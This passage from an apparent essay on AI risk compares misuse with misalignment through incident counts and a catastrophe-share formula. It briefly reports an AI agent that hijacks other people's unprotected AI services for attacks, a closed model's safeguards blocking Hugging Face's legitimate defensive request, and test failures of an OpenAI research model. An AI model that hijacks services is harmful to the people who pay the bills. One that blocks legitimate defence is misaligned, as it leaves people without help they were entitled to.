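Some misuse of closed models is hidden too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an agent that looks for other people's poorly protected AI services and uses them to do its work. The victims pay the bill, and the attacker stays anonymous and avoids being banned.

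Lists of harms also leave out the benefits of diffusion. When Hugging Face was under attack in July, it first tried to get help from a closed model, but the model's safeguards blocked the request. Forlini reports that the company then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself.

### From incidents to catastrophes

Common incidents are not necessarily the likeliest to lead to catastrophe. If source *i* produces *n*ᵢ incidents and each has a small chance *q*ᵢ of becoming a catastrophe, its share of the total risk is roughly

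*n*ᵢ*q*ᵢ / (*n*₁*q*₁ + *n*₂*q*₂ + …).

Incident counts alone can support almost any forecast of the balance between misuse and misalignment, because nobody knows the relative odds of each kind of incident becoming a catastrophe. The table lists six cases of misuse and test failures at three companies. If we count those failures as three cases of misalignment, and each is ten times as likely as a case of misuse to become a catastrophe, misalignment accounts for 83% of the risk from these two sources. If each is a tenth as likely, misalignment accounts for 5%.

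The misuse cases in the table also all involve hacking, while many of the worst fears about misuse concern biology. A group that used AI to make a dangerous virus might not carry out smaller attacks first that would serve as a warning. Power could also become more concentrated for years through legal purchases and government contracts without anything that looks like an incident.

Visible failures can also reduce later risk. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down the research model and its derivatives and began rebuilding its test systems. It has much less reason to fix a failure that nobody notices. METR's agreement with OpenAI also didn't cover whether the same agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so that is still unknown.
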